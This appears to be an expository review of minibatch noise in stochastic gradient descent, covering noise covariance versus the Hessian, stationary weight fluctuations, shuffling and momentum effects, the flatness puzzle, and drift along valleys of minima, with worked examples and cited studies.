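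Gradients offer some evidence about which weight directions real networks use to fit wrong labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) measured how many directions the last-layer gradients of individual training examples effectively occupy. This number rose while image classifiers memorised wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. Its peak increased from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60 per cent corruption. The paper attributes the rise to corrupted examples whose gradients point in weak or previously unused directions. Benign overfitting would require this, but weak directions protect predictions only if new inputs seldom use them. Loss gradients also do not measure how far the weights moved, and in several of the paper's settings test accuracy later fell.

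The largest departure from the local formula occurs when fitting the noise changes the Jacobian. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies networks with m hidden units and small initial output weights, trained on a target that depends on a single unknown direction of the input. The network finds this direction in a time that does not grow with m, and training and test error fall together. Test error then stays roughly constant for a long period. At times of order m, the network begins to fit the label noise, and in doing so it loses the direction it had found. Test error rises to the level of a kernel method, which learns no features.

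A label-shift formula evaluated at the good intermediate weights would leave out this loss, because it holds the features fixed and includes only the variance around them. The deeper networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová evidently fit random labels without a comparable loss, but how training brings them to such a solution is still unknown.

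## What determines the size and direction of minibatch noise?

Minibatch noise displaces the weights beyond the label shift, and its covariance S sets the size and direction of the random steps.

### The covariance of a batch gradient

Under squared loss, example i has the gradient gᵢ = rᵢJᵢᵀ, and the full gradient g is the average of the gᵢ over the training set. If SGD samples with replacement, a batch gradient is the average of b independent draws from these n gradients. Averaging b independent draws divides the covariance of one draw by b, so

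S = (1/b) [ (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ggᵀ ].

At a minimum of the training loss g is zero, and close to one it is small, which leaves

S ≈ (1/bn) Σ rᵢ² JᵢᵀJᵢ.

Doubling the batch size halves every entry of S, which reduces the typical error by a factor of √2. Most training code samples without replacement, which makes successive batches correlated. Each example contributes noise along its own Jacobian row, in proportion to its squared residual. An example with three times the residual of another therefore contributes nine times as much noise if their Jacobian rows have the same length.

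In the two-weight regression with one wrong label, the residuals at the shifted minimum are −0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. For b = 1, the formula gives variances of 0.08 for the w₁ gradient and 0.0002 for the w₂ gradient, with a covariance of 0.004. Their correlation is exactly 1 because only the first and fourth examples have nonzero residuals, and their inputs lie on the same line.

### What keeps the noise alive

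At interpolation all the residuals are zero, and so is S. The noise also shrinks as the weights approach an interpolating minimum. If the weights are displaced from the minimum by a small δw, the residuals are about Jᵢδw, so halving δw halves the typical size of the noise. SGD can therefore converge to such a minimum with a constant learning rate. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, contrast this with the usual assumption in optimisation theory that the noise variance only has a fixed upper bound, under which SGD needs a decaying learning rate to converge.

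Fixed label noise prevents this when the model cannot fit every label. The part of the label errors that the model cannot reproduce stays in the residuals, and each new batch samples it again. In linear regression with fewer weights than examples, the average squared residual at the minimum is

σ²(1 − d/n),

which is less than σ² because least squares fits part of the label errors. Ziyin and colleagues find the same factor in high-dimensional regression, where S contains the term σ²(1 − d/n)G_train/b if d is below n and no such term otherwise. With 100 examples, the residual variance is 0.8σ² for 20 weights and only 0.1σ² for 90. The label shift changes in the opposite direction, since its prediction variance rises from 0.253σ² to 10σ² between the same two models. A model just short of interpolation thus has little minibatch noise and a very large label shift.

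The residual variance also differs between examples. It equals σ²(1 − hᵢ) for the i-th example, where the leverage hᵢ is the change in prediction i when label i rises by one. Examples with unusual inputs have high leverage, so the model fits their labels closely, including any errors in them. If only one example provides information about some direction, its leverage is 1 and its residual is zero, so that example adds nothing to minibatch noise.

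Residuals can also be larger because the model is too simple for the true rule or has a penalty on its weights. Either can leave residuals even when all labels are correct. With a penalty, the gradient of the data loss is not zero at the minimum because it must balance the penalty's gradient. The term −ggᵀ therefore stays in the formula, and Ziyin and colleagues show that it removes some noise along a single direction.

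### Replacing S with the Hessian

S requires the gradients of individual examples, and it is awkward to use in theory. Many papers therefore assume that it is proportional to the Hessian. For squared loss, this takes two approximations. The first replaces each rᵢ² by the average squared residual, which equals 2L:

S ≈ (2L/b) G_train.

The first approximation is accurate if the size of an example's residual is unrelated to its Jacobian row. The second, replacing G_train with the Hessian, is accurate if the residual-weighted curvature of the model is negligible. Ziyin and colleagues derive the combined formula by assuming that every example's loss is close to the average.

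That assumption fails in the two-weight regression, where the four losses are 0.02, 0, 0 and 0.02. The approximation still gives the correct variances, 0.08 and 0.0002, because u² and v² do not vary between examples. But it gives a covariance of zero, which treats the noise in the two weights as independent, when SGD moves both weights together along one line.

With fresh label noise, S is exactly proportional to the Hessian of the average loss at weights that fit the correct labels. At those weights, the residual on each draw is the new label error with its sign reversed. This error is independent of the input, so S = σ²G_train/b, and G_train is the Hessian.

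For classification the usual argument is different. Cross-entropy loss is ℓ = −ln p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the label y. The probabilities of all possible labels sum to one whatever the weights, so the second derivative of the sum is zero. Writing this out gives the Fisher identity:

average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ = average of ∇²ℓ, for labels drawn from the model's own probabilities.

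If the training labels also follow those probabilities, S equals the Hessian divided by b at a minimum of the loss. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) used this equality near the true parameters, and *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) uses it for models close to convergence.

Even after training converges, the noise may not match the Hessian. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on each of many similar examples. The curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The residual here is the probability minus the label, and its square is 0.0001 for a correctly predicted example and 0.98 for a wrong one. If one label in a hundred goes against the prediction, the average squared residual is 0.0099, which matches the curvature. But if the network has fitted every label, the average is only 0.0001, and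 the noise is 99 times weaker than the Hessian implies.

In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out that with one fixed label per input, the match requires the model to give each input's label a probability of exactly 1. A softmax classifier, which turns its outputs into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, can do this only with infinite weights. Its minibatch noise therefore never quite vanishes, even at 100 per cent training accuracy.

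More data does not make the approximation accurate either. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of estimating the mean of some data points by minimising the average of half the squared distance. The Hessian is the identity matrix, but the covariance of the gradients is the covariance of the data, however many points there are. The paper also reports exact calculations of both matrices for small image classifiers, using images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The matrices were not aligned early in training but soon became closely aligned, although the gradient covariance remained larger than the Hessian. A few confidently wrong predictions could cause such a difference, since each adds far more to the gradient covariance than to the Hessian.

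### Why the units do not match

Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but S by 100, because S contains products of two gradients. No universal constant can therefore relate the Hessian to S. Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that the Hessian has units of loss per squared weight, while S has units of squared loss per squared weight. The factor 2L in the squared-loss formula supplies the extra unit of loss. It also makes the noise vanish at zero loss, which a fixed multiple of the Hessian would not do.

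The Fisher identity avoids the problem by fixing the scale of the loss. Squared loss must be divided by σ² to be the negative log-likelihood of Gaussian label errors. With that scaling, S equals the Hessian divided by b. For the ordinary squared loss, whose Hessian is H, this becomes S = σ²H/b. Papers that use S = H/b for the unscaled loss omit the factor σ².

### Per-example Hessians

Zhang and colleagues propose a different relation, which uses the Hessian hₚ of each example's own loss. They consider one fully connected layer with weight matrix W and input a. Replacing a by the input a + Δa of another example of the same class changes the layer's output by WΔa. A change ΔW in the weights has the same effect on the first example if ΔW a = WΔa, and the smallest such change is

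ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖².

The difference between the two examples' losses thus becomes a small movement of the weights, Δw. To leading order the difference between their gradients is hₚΔw. S is half the average outer product of the gradient difference between two batches, so pairing up similar examples expresses it through the matrices hₚ. If the movements Δw are independent between pairs and equally large in all directions, with variance σ_w², then

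S ≈ (σ_w²/2b) · average of hₚ², whereas H = average of hₚ.

The units now match, since squared curvature times squared weight gives squared loss per squared weight.

Let Hᵢᵢ be the curvature along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian and Sᵢᵢ the noise variance along it. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so Sᵢᵢ is at least a constant times Hᵢᵢ². If every example's curvature is between 0 and κ_max, then Sᵢᵢ is at most a constant times κ_max Hᵢᵢ. A power law Sᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ that continues down to very small curvatures must therefore have γ between 1 and 2.

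The derivation does not hold at exact interpolation under squared loss, where S is zero but the average of hₚ² is not. Images of the same class still differ, so the movements Δw must then lie in directions that hₚ maps to zero, and they cannot be equally large in all directions. The relation is therefore more useful for describing how noise varies between directions than for estimating its overall size.

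The experiments used networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each fit covered the 200 to 1,500 sharpest directions of a single fully connected layer with about 2,500 weights. In the convolutional networks, this was the layer after the convolutions. The table lists the mean exponents over four runs for 3, 6 and 10 image classes, in that order.

| Dataset and network | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
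|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.07, 1.01, 0.96 | 1.22, 1.19, 1.14 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.99, 1.03, 0.98 | 1.38, 1.33, 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.12, 1.03, 1.00 | 1.27, 1.43, 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 | 1.10, 1.08, 1.08 |

Noise is thus nearly proportional to curvature for squared loss and grows faster than curvature for cross-entropy. Three squared-loss exponents are slightly below 1, which can happen because the fits cover a limited range of curvatures. The exponents computed from per-example Hessians are all within 0.07 of the measured ones.

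The networks being compared differed in more than their loss function. The cross-entropy networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy, whereas the squared-loss networks only had to exceed 95 per cent, and some pairs differed in dataset size or training time. In the cross-entropy runs shown in detail, the exponent also rose during training. The squared-loss networks had a softmax before the loss, so they were not ordinary regression models.

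To find the cause of the difference, Zhang and colleagues altered the per-example Hessians, each of which has one dominant eigenvalue. If the size of this eigenvalue is unrelated to the direction of its eigenvector, noise is proportional to curvature. Replacing the dominant eigenvalues with their mean hardly changed the results for squared loss, but it lowered the cross-entropy exponent from about 1.4 to 1. This suggests that in cross-entropy networks the examples with the strongest curvature share particular directions. But the intervention also suppressed all but 36 of the 200 examples, so it changed more than the link between size and direction. It is still not known why cross-entropy produces this link. The two-class example gives a hint, because for a confidently correct prediction with error probability q, curvature is proportional to q and noise to q².

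The directions of S and H agree well but not perfectly. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the average absolute correlation between noise components along different Hessian eigenvectors was 0.066. Rotating S at random, which keeps its eigenvalues but scrambles its directions, would give about 0.2. A more standard measure, the size of SH − HS, sometimes showed worse alignment than its random baseline, because it gives most weight to correlations involving the few sharpest directions, where the remaining misalignment is concentrated.

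Each exponent describes a single layer. In a network with four hidden weight matrices, the exponent fell from about 1.39 in the layer nearest the input to 1.11 in the one nearest the output. No single power law fitted the combined layers, but the average of hₚ² still predicted the noise well.

### Diffusion models

Ding, Quan and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, extend the question to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise. They define a loss for each noising path as the log-ratio of its probability under the true process to its probability under the learned reverse process. The exponential of minus this loss averages exactly 1. Expanding this identity gives a mean loss equal to half the loss's variance, plus higher-order terms. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights then connects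 the Hessian to the covariance of the gradients.

The argument applies to any architecture and closely resembles the Fisher identity, which also follows from probabilities summing to one. It does not prove proportionality, because the expansion contains other terms that may not be small away from the optimum.

In a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, minibatch noise increased with curvature in convolutional, attention, normalisation and fully connected layers. The exponent relating noise to curvature was about 1 across layers but smaller within each layer. In the classifiers, by contrast, individual layers had exponents close to 1 or higher, and the combined layers followed no single law. An overall exponent near 1 is plausible for a diffusion model because training redraws the noise added to each image at every step, much like fresh label noise. The measurements cover only subsets of about 1,000 weights,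 so they cannot show whether the relation holds for the whole matrix.

### What the approximation is still good for

Some calculations need only one number from S. Near a minimum, the noise in a single step raises the expected training loss by

½η² Tr(HS).

*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), a study of scale parameters in language models, lists three common assumptions about the noise covariance S: equal noise in all directions, a fixed multiple of H, and 2L times H. The increase is proportional to Tr(H) under the first assumption and to Tr(H²) under the other two. Under the third, it is also proportional to the loss. In the two-weight regression, the true value of Tr(HS) is 0.32. The formula (2L/b)H gives exactly this value even though the covariance is wrong, while equal noise in both directions with the same total variance gives 0.16.

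Wang and Wu show that this success is fairly general. They prove that, for linear models with Gaussian inputs, the approximation gives Tr(G_train S) to within a constant factor, however many weights the model has. Their guarantee for two-layer networks is much looser, allowing errors of up to about a hundredfold either way for an activation function whose slope varies between 0.1 and 1. In their simulations, the ratio of the approximate value to the true one stayed close to 1. Along individual Hessian directions, the match was good in small networks but clearly looser in the larger image classifiers ResNet-38 and VGG-13.

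Proportionality up to constants is also enough for studying how training scales, and *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) uses it to compare the two optimisers. How much the direction of the noise matters depends on the optimiser. Thomas and colleagues simulated a quadratic loss with 20 weights, with the total noise variance fixed and the best learning rate chosen in each case. To reduce the excess loss to 0.01, SGD needed 2,090 steps when the noise was proportional to H and 1,731 when it was proportional to the inverse of H. Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature, needed 29 steps with the first kind of noise and 2,663 with the second.

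The approximation is least reliable in flat directions. If γ is 1.5, a direction with one ten-thousandth of the highest curvature has one millionth of the highest noise variance. A proportional model fitted to the sharpest direction therefore overstates the variance in the flat direction a hundredfold. This error hardly affects Tr(HS), but it can matter for the displacement of the weights, because the loss pulls them back only weakly along flat directions.

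## How far do the weights wander around a minimum?

The size of the stationary fluctuation depends on the balance between the random pushes from the minibatches and the loss gradient's pull back toward the minimum. A single weight is enough to show this balance.

### One weight

Let the loss near the minimum be ½a δw², where a is the curvature, and let each batch gradient contain noise ξ with mean zero and variance S. One SGD step is then

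δw ← (1 − ηa)δw − ηξ.

The noise averages to zero wherever the weight happens to be, so squaring and averaging leaves no cross term. The variance C of the displacement therefore follows

C ← (1 − ηa)²C + η²S.

In the stationary state a step leaves C unchanged. Solving for C gives

C = ηS / (a(2 − ηa)), which is about ηS/2a when ηa is small.

The typical displacement grows with the square root of η, as Dieuleveut and colleagues found for general well-curved losses. Doubling the batch size halves S and so halves C. When ηa exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous displacement, and the weight diverges.

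Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive this result and its version for many weights directly from the SGD update. Most earlier theory modeled SGD as random motion in continuous time, which amounts to dropping ηa from the denominator.

In the two-weight regression with one wrong label, w₁ has curvature 4 and noise variance 0.08 for b = 1. With η = 0.1, C is 0.00125, which corresponds to a typical displacement of 0.035. The small-step formula gives C = 0.001. For w₂, the curvature is 0.01 and the noise variance at the minimum is only 0.0002, but C is again about 0.001. The noise in w₂ is much weaker, but its effects last far longer because each step removes only 0.1 per cent of a displacement in w₂, compared with 40 per cent in w₁.

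### Many weights

With many weights, the Hessian H replaces a, and S and C become matrices. The same steps give C = (I − ηH)C(I − ηH) + η²S, or

HC + CH − ηHCH = ηS.

This is the discrete form of the Lyapunov equation, and the continuous-time form lacks the term −ηHCH. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with curvatures aᵢ, each entry can be solved separately:

Cᵢⱼ = ηSᵢⱼ / (aᵢ + aⱼ − ηaᵢaⱼ).

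In the two-weight regression, the noise in w₁ and w₂ is perfectly correlated, but their displacements have a correlation of only about 0.08. This is because the displacement of w₁ depends on noise from only the last few steps, while that of w₂ accumulates noise from roughly the last thousand.

The equation holds even if the noise is non-Gaussian or varies with the weights' position. But S has to be the noise covariance averaged over the positions the weights visit, not the covariance at the minimum. In the example, the wandering of w₁ enlarges the residuals and raises the average noise in w₂ by a quarter, so the variance of w₂ is also about 0.00125.

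Taking the trace of both sides and dropping the term in ηHCH gives a simple result:

Tr(HC) ≈ (η/2) Tr(S).

Fluctuation thus raises the average training loss by about ηTr(S)/4, regardless of the noise's direction. When H is close to G_test, the prediction variance is about (η/2)Tr(S). The total effect on predictions is therefore much easier to calculate than the movement of individual weights.

The shape of C depends on how the noise relates to the curvature. For small steps, the variance Cᵢᵢ is about ηSᵢᵢ/(2aᵢ), so noise of equal strength in all directions moves the weights farthest where the loss is flattest. If Sᵢᵢ is proportional to aᵢ, the variance is the same in every direction. If Sᵢᵢ grows as aᵢ^γ with γ above 1, as Zhang and colleagues measured for cross-entropy, the variance is largest in the sharp directions.

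### Noisy linear regression

In linear regression with noisy labels, S is approximately (σ_r²/b)H, where σ_r² is the variance of the residuals at the minimum. Substituting this into the small-step equation gives

C ≈ (ησ_r²/2b) I,

and, if the test inputs are distributed like the training inputs,

prediction variance ≈ (ησ_r²/2b) Tr(H).

A sharper minimum therefore has a larger prediction variance at the same learning rate, batch size and residual variance. At interpolation, the prediction variance is zero however sharp the minimum is.

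The regression with 100 examples, 20 whitened inputs and σ² = 1 has a residual variance of 0.8. For η = 0.05 and b = 10, C is about 0.002 in each direction, so the prediction variance is 20 × 0.002 = 0.04. The label shift contributes 0.253, about six times as much.

Below interpolation, the prediction variance from fluctuation around the minimum is proportional to d(1 − d/n), because adding weights creates more directions for fluctuation but shrinks the residuals. This variance is largest at 50 weights, where it is about 0.06, and falls to 0.02 at 90. At 90 weights, label noise contributes 10 by shifting the minimum, so the double descent peak comes from this shift rather than from the fluctuation.

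With 500 weights the model interpolates and the stationary fluctuation is zero, but SGD needs a smaller learning rate to converge. Each input now has a squared length of about 500. Ignoring the other examples, a step with η = 0.05 and b = 10 changes an example's residual from r to r − (0.05/10) × 500r = −1.5r, so SGD diverges. With η = 0.02 and the same batch size, a step removes the residual almost completely, and SGD converges to an interpolating solution.

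### Large steps and small batches

The divergence shows that the noise around a minimum can depend on how far the weights have already moved from it. Each batch has its own curvature as well as its own gradient, and this random curvature multiplies the existing displacement. Ziyin and colleagues account for this effect exactly for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data.

For one weight and b = 1, let x be the input, with variance a, and let ε be the label error. The step is δw ← (1 − ηx²)δw + ηxε. Since x⁴ averages 3a² for a Gaussian, the variance follows

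C ← (1 − 2ηa + 3η²a²)C + η²aσ².

A fixed curvature would give a² in place of 3a². In a batch of b examples, the average of x² is less variable, and 3a² becomes a² + 2a²/b. Solving for C gives

C = (ησ²/b) / (2 − ηa − 2ηa/b).

The small-step estimate has 2 in the denominator. With ηa = 0.5 and b = 1, the exact denominator is 0.5, so the true variance is four times the estimate. With b = 32, the exact denominator is 1.47 and the true variance is 1.36 times the estimate. Even with very large batches, the factor is still 1.33, because the finite-step term −ηa does not depend on batch size.

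This formula shows when scaling η with b fails. To train faster with similar results, practitioners often multiply the learning rate η and the batch size b by the same number. This keeps the noise scale η/b constant, and with it the terms ησ²/b and 2ηa/b, but ηa grows. The table shows what happens to one weight as η and b rise together.

| Batch size b | ηa | Variance relative to the small-step estimate |
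|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 1 | 2.06 |
| 128 | 2 | no finite value |

The small-step estimate is the same in every row, so scaling preserves the fluctuation as long as ηa is small in the sharpest directions.

The 1/b² correction at small batch sizes contains η through the factor κ used by Ziyin and colleagues, so it too stays constant when η/b does. Small batches therefore make the simple formula inaccurate but do not by themselves break the scaling. Ziyin and colleagues instead attribute a failure at small batch sizes to this correction, which they describe as lacking a matching η.

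Small batches cause more trouble when there are many weights, because displacement in any direction adds to the residuals and so to the noise in every other direction. For d whitened inputs, their result becomes

C = (ησ²/b) / (2 − η − (d + 1)η/b) in each direction.

For the 20-weight regression, replacing σ² by the residual variance of 0.8 raises the prediction variance from 0.04 to 0.043. With b = 1, C has no finite value once η exceeds about 0.09. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that the same dependence on size limits the learning rate of neural networks. When they trained two-layer networks on MNIST with η = 0.5, the training loss began to fluctuate violently at a width of about 200. Dividing η by the width kept the fluctuation roughly constant. They measured only the first epoch (one pass through the training set), so the results concern the stability of training, not its stationary state.

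Random curvature also makes large excursions more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. For one weight, Ziyin and colleagues estimate that moments of the displacement become infinite from order 2b/(ηa) − b upward. With ηa = 0.5, this order is 3 for b = 1, so the variance is finite but a poor guide to the largest excursions. For b = 32 it is 96, and the tails hardly matter. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) solve the continuous-time version of this model exactly. Its stationary distribution exists for every learning rate, but the expected squared error becomes infinite when η/b passes a threshold set by the data.

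### Momentum

Most training adds momentum, which carries a fraction μ of each step over into the next. Liu and colleagues find that for one weight with fixed noise variance S, the stationary variance becomes

C = ηS / ((1 − μ)a(2 − ηa/(1 + μ))).

For small steps, momentum has the same effect as raising the learning rate to η/(1 − μ). The common setting μ = 0.9 increases the variance tenfold if η stays the same.

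Momentum lowers the variance slightly if η is reduced to keep η/(1 − μ) constant, because the finite-step term ηa/(1 + μ) becomes much smaller. In the one-weight regression with ηa = 0.5 and b = 32, the exact variance is 1.36 times the small-step estimate without momentum, and 1.03 times with μ = 0.9 and a tenth of the learning rate. With b = 1, the ratio falls only from 4 to about 2, because momentum does not remove the effect of random batch curvature.

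### Measured weights and the flatness puzzle

These results are all theoretical and cover only quadratic losses or linear regression. Measurements on neural networks at first appeared to contradict them. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, using cross-entropy, b = 50 and η = 0.1. Late in training, when the loss was changing slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for 10 epochs. They then applied principal component analysis to these weights to find the perpendicular directions in which they varied most.

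The weights were still drifting steadily in the leading direction, which roughly scaled up the difference between the output for the correct class and the other outputs. Increasing this difference keeps lowering cross-entropy, so there was no fixed minimum along that direction. In the other directions the weights moved randomly, and the first 35 or so components contained over 90 per cent of the remaining variance.

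Feng and Tu measured the flatness F of each direction as the width of the region in which the loss stays below e times its value at the solution. The variance of the weights along a direction fell approximately as F⁻⁴, for several batch sizes and learning rates. Since curvature is proportional to 1/F², the variance was approximately proportional to the square of the curvature. The weights therefore moved least in the flattest directions, whereas a particle in a fixed landscape at constant temperature moves most in them.

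Noise that grows with curvature explains part of this, but not an exponent as large as 2. Stationary variance proportional to curvature squared would require noise proportional to curvature cubed, but Zhang and colleagues measured noise exponents between 0.96 and 1.51. Feng and Tu's own theory, which gives each minibatch loss a random minimum and random curvature, predicts variance proportional to curvature (F⁻²). They attribute the difference to approximations in the theory. Their derivation of the exponent also assumes times much shorter than the loss needs to pull the weights back, so it does not describe a stationary state.

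The choice of directions could explain much of the excess. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) simulated SGD for 12,000 steps in 2,500 dimensions, with the same curvature and noise in every direction. The variance was the same along all the original axes, as expected, but differed greatly between principal components, because principal component analysis picks out the directions in which a finite sample happened to vary most.

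They then repeated the comparison on the 450 weights in the first layer of LeNet, a small convolutional network. Along the principal components, the variance grew as curvature to the power 1.54. Along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which do not depend on the recorded path, the exponent was 1.02. So the inverse relation between variance and flatness holds in this network, but it is weaker than Feng and Tu reported.

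### Sampling without replacement

The simple theory predicts equal variances when noise is proportional to curvature, so an exponent of 1 still conflicts with it. Kühn and Rosenow attribute the difference to sampling without replacement, in which training shuffles the examples and uses each once per epoch instead of drawing every batch independently.

Suppose an epoch has M batches and the weights barely move during it. The M batch gradients then average to the full gradient, so their noise terms add up to zero. The noise in any two batches must therefore have a correlation of −1/(M − 1). This correlation is tiny for a thousand batches, but there are so many pairs that the noise cancels completely over the epoch.

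In a steep direction the weight forgets a kick long before the epoch ends, and the cancellation makes little difference. In a flat direction the pull of the loss is negligible within one epoch. The weight wanders away from its starting point and returns to it as the remaining batches cancel the earlier ones. After k of the M steps, the variance of its distance from the starting point is η²S k(M − k)/(M − 1). Averaging over the epoch gives

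C ≈ η²SM/6.

The curvature no longer appears in the formula except through S. If the noise is proportional to curvature, then so is the variance of the weights. With momentum, the right-hand side is divided by (1 − μ)². The formulas for flat and steep directions agree at the crossover curvature

a = 3(1 − μ)/(ηM).

Shuffling can reduce the fluctuation well beyond the flattest directions. In the 20-weight regression with η = 0.05, b = 10 and 10 batches per epoch, the crossover is at a curvature of 6 and the largest curvature is typically near 2, so shuffling reduces the fluctuation in every direction. The prediction variance drops to about a sixth of its value for independent batches, from 0.04 to less than 0.01.

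Kühn and Rosenow tested the theory on a LeNet with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, a small weight penalty, momentum 0.9 and b = 50. After 100 epochs the network classified all the training images and 63 per cent of the test images correctly. They then held η at 0.0007 for 20 more epochs and tracked the weights along the 5,000 sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian. Because the weights were still drifting, they subtracted the average velocity before computing variances.

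The crossover curvature is about 0.43 in this setting, and only 35 of the 5,000 eigenvectors have a higher curvature. Below the crossover, the variance of the weights grew as curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. The measured correlation of the noise between steps also matched the theory. Kühn and Rosenow calculate from the curvatures that fluctuation along these eigenvectors adds 62 per cent less to the training loss than it would if the variance were the same in all directions.

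Their control experiment supports this explanation. When they drew batches with replacement during the final 20 epochs, the anticorrelation disappeared and the variance was constant over a much wider range of curvatures. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, which they attribute to the limited observation time.

The results were similar in other settings, with some scatter. In ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, the exponent for the flatter of the 400 sharpest directions was 0.82 ± 0.10. For LeNet, they also tried five values each of the learning rate, momentum and batch size. The crossover moved roughly as predicted, although the deviations from the prediction were larger than the differences between random seeds.

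Directions below the crossover still affect predictions. Setting the components of LeNet's weight vector along the 35 sharpest eigenvectors to zero lowered test accuracy only from 63 to 54 per cent, and accuracy reached chance level after about 7,000 components were removed. Flat directions therefore hold useful information. However, zeroing these components changes the weights far more than late fluctuation does, so the test does not show that wandering along flat directions is harmful.

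### Directions that do not settle

The stationary formulas also assume that training has lasted long enough. For one weight that starts at the minimum, independent noise gives a variance after t steps of

C_t = C(1 − (1 − ηa)^{2t}).

When t is much smaller than 1/(2ηa), this is approximately tη²S, the variance of a free random walk. If the noise is proportional to curvature, so is the variance in these directions. The variance then falls as flatness increases, simply because the weights have had too little time to spread along the flat directions.

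*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the flatness puzzle, based on a similar formula for SGD with replacement that includes random batch curvature. According to the formula, near a minimum the variance levels off at almost the same value in steep directions, but keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps in nearly flat ones.

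They observed both behaviours in two networks small enough for them to compute the full Hessian, an image classifier with 386 weights and a language model with about 960. For the classifier, they launched 1,000 SGD runs from the same trained weights and measured how far the runs separated. Most directions had curvature close to zero, and the runs kept spreading along these while staying confined along the steep ones. The theory reproduced the pattern of variances but did not predict their overall size.

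A larger test used a language model with 6.6 million weights and 50 runs for each of three learning rates. It measured only the 20 sharpest directions, so it doesn't show whether the weights spread in flat ones. The variance levelled off at a value roughly proportional to η. At η = 0.01, where ηa was about 0.5, the continuous-time estimate was about 23 per cent too low, close to the 25 per cent that the one-weight formula implies.

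The levels were nearly independent of curvature, but this is a weak test because the curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8. The starting point was also not a true minimum. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, and the validation loss was 6.63 (a perplexity of about 760), which is poor for a language model.

Shuffling and limited time are compatible explanations for small variances in flat directions. A random walk observed for T steps has an average variance of η²ST/6 around its own mean, which is the expression for shuffled batches with T in place of M. Kühn and Rosenow observed LeNet for 20 epochs, so with independent batches the variance should start to fall at about a twentieth of the crossover curvature, which agrees with their control experiment. With shuffling, cancellation within each epoch limits the variance before the observation time does. Ignashin and colleagues also found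 that shuffling strongly reduced the spread of runs in their 386-weight classifier, which suggests that their results from sampling with replacement overstate how far weights spread in ordinary training.

How long the weights keep spreading depends on the curvature. If the curvature is positive, however small, a stationary state exists in the quadratic theory, but the weights may take far longer to reach it than training lasts. At zero curvature, any steady independent noise keeps the variance growing. With negative curvature, the variance grows exponentially until the quadratic approximation fails.

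A direction of zero curvature may have no noise to spread the weights along it. In the regression with a single training example, SGD never moves along the line of minima. Ignashin and colleagues model the noise as a term proportional to curvature plus a small constant, and this constant produces the spreading at zero curvature. They add it mainly to handle negative eigenvalues, so their formula assumes the spreading rather than explaining it.

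In some exactly flat directions, minibatch noise even stops the weights from spreading. Ziyin, Li and Ueda study models whose outputs stay the same when one weight u is multiplied by a positive number and another weight w is divided by it. Networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, have this symmetry in every hidden unit. In the simplest case the loss depends only on the product uw. If g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to that product, an SGD step changes u by −ηgw and w by −ηgu. Squaring and subtracting gives

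u² − w² ← (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²).

As long as g does not vanish and the steps are small, the difference between u² and w² shrinks, even though the loss is flat along the curve where uw is constant. In their simulation, SGD approached u² = w², while gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in all directions wandered along the flat direction without limit.

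## How does the wandering push weights towards particular minima?

Weights near an isolated minimum fluctuate around that one point. In an overparameterised model, the minima are usually connected. Each label that the model fits exactly puts one condition on the weights, so with d weights and n labels the minima generally form a smooth surface of dimension d − n, possibly in several pieces. The loss is constant along this surface, so its gradient does not move the weights along it. Fluctuations away from the surface can still make the weights drift along it, because the curvature of the loss differs from one minimum to the next.

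### A valley with two weights

A model with two weights, u and v, and output f = uv is enough to show the drift. With a single training label of 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², and every point on the curve uv = 1 is a minimum. The Jacobian is (v, u). On the curve, the Hessian therefore has one eigenvalue of zero, for movement along the curve, and one of u² + v², which is also its trace. The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so the curve is like the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper at (2, 0.5).

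At a small distance s to either side of the valley floor, the loss is about ½s²Tr(H). This loss is lower where the trace is smaller, so the gradient pulls the weights along the valley in that direction. The pull depends on s², so it is the same on both sides. Fluctuations across the valley that average to zero therefore produce a steady pull towards the flatter part.

Fresh label noise keeps this fluctuation going. Suppose each step uses a new label 1 + ε, and let ρ = uv − 1 − ε be the residual. As with any loss that depends only on the product of two weights, the imbalance Δ = u² − v² follows

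Δ ← (1 − η²ρ²)Δ.

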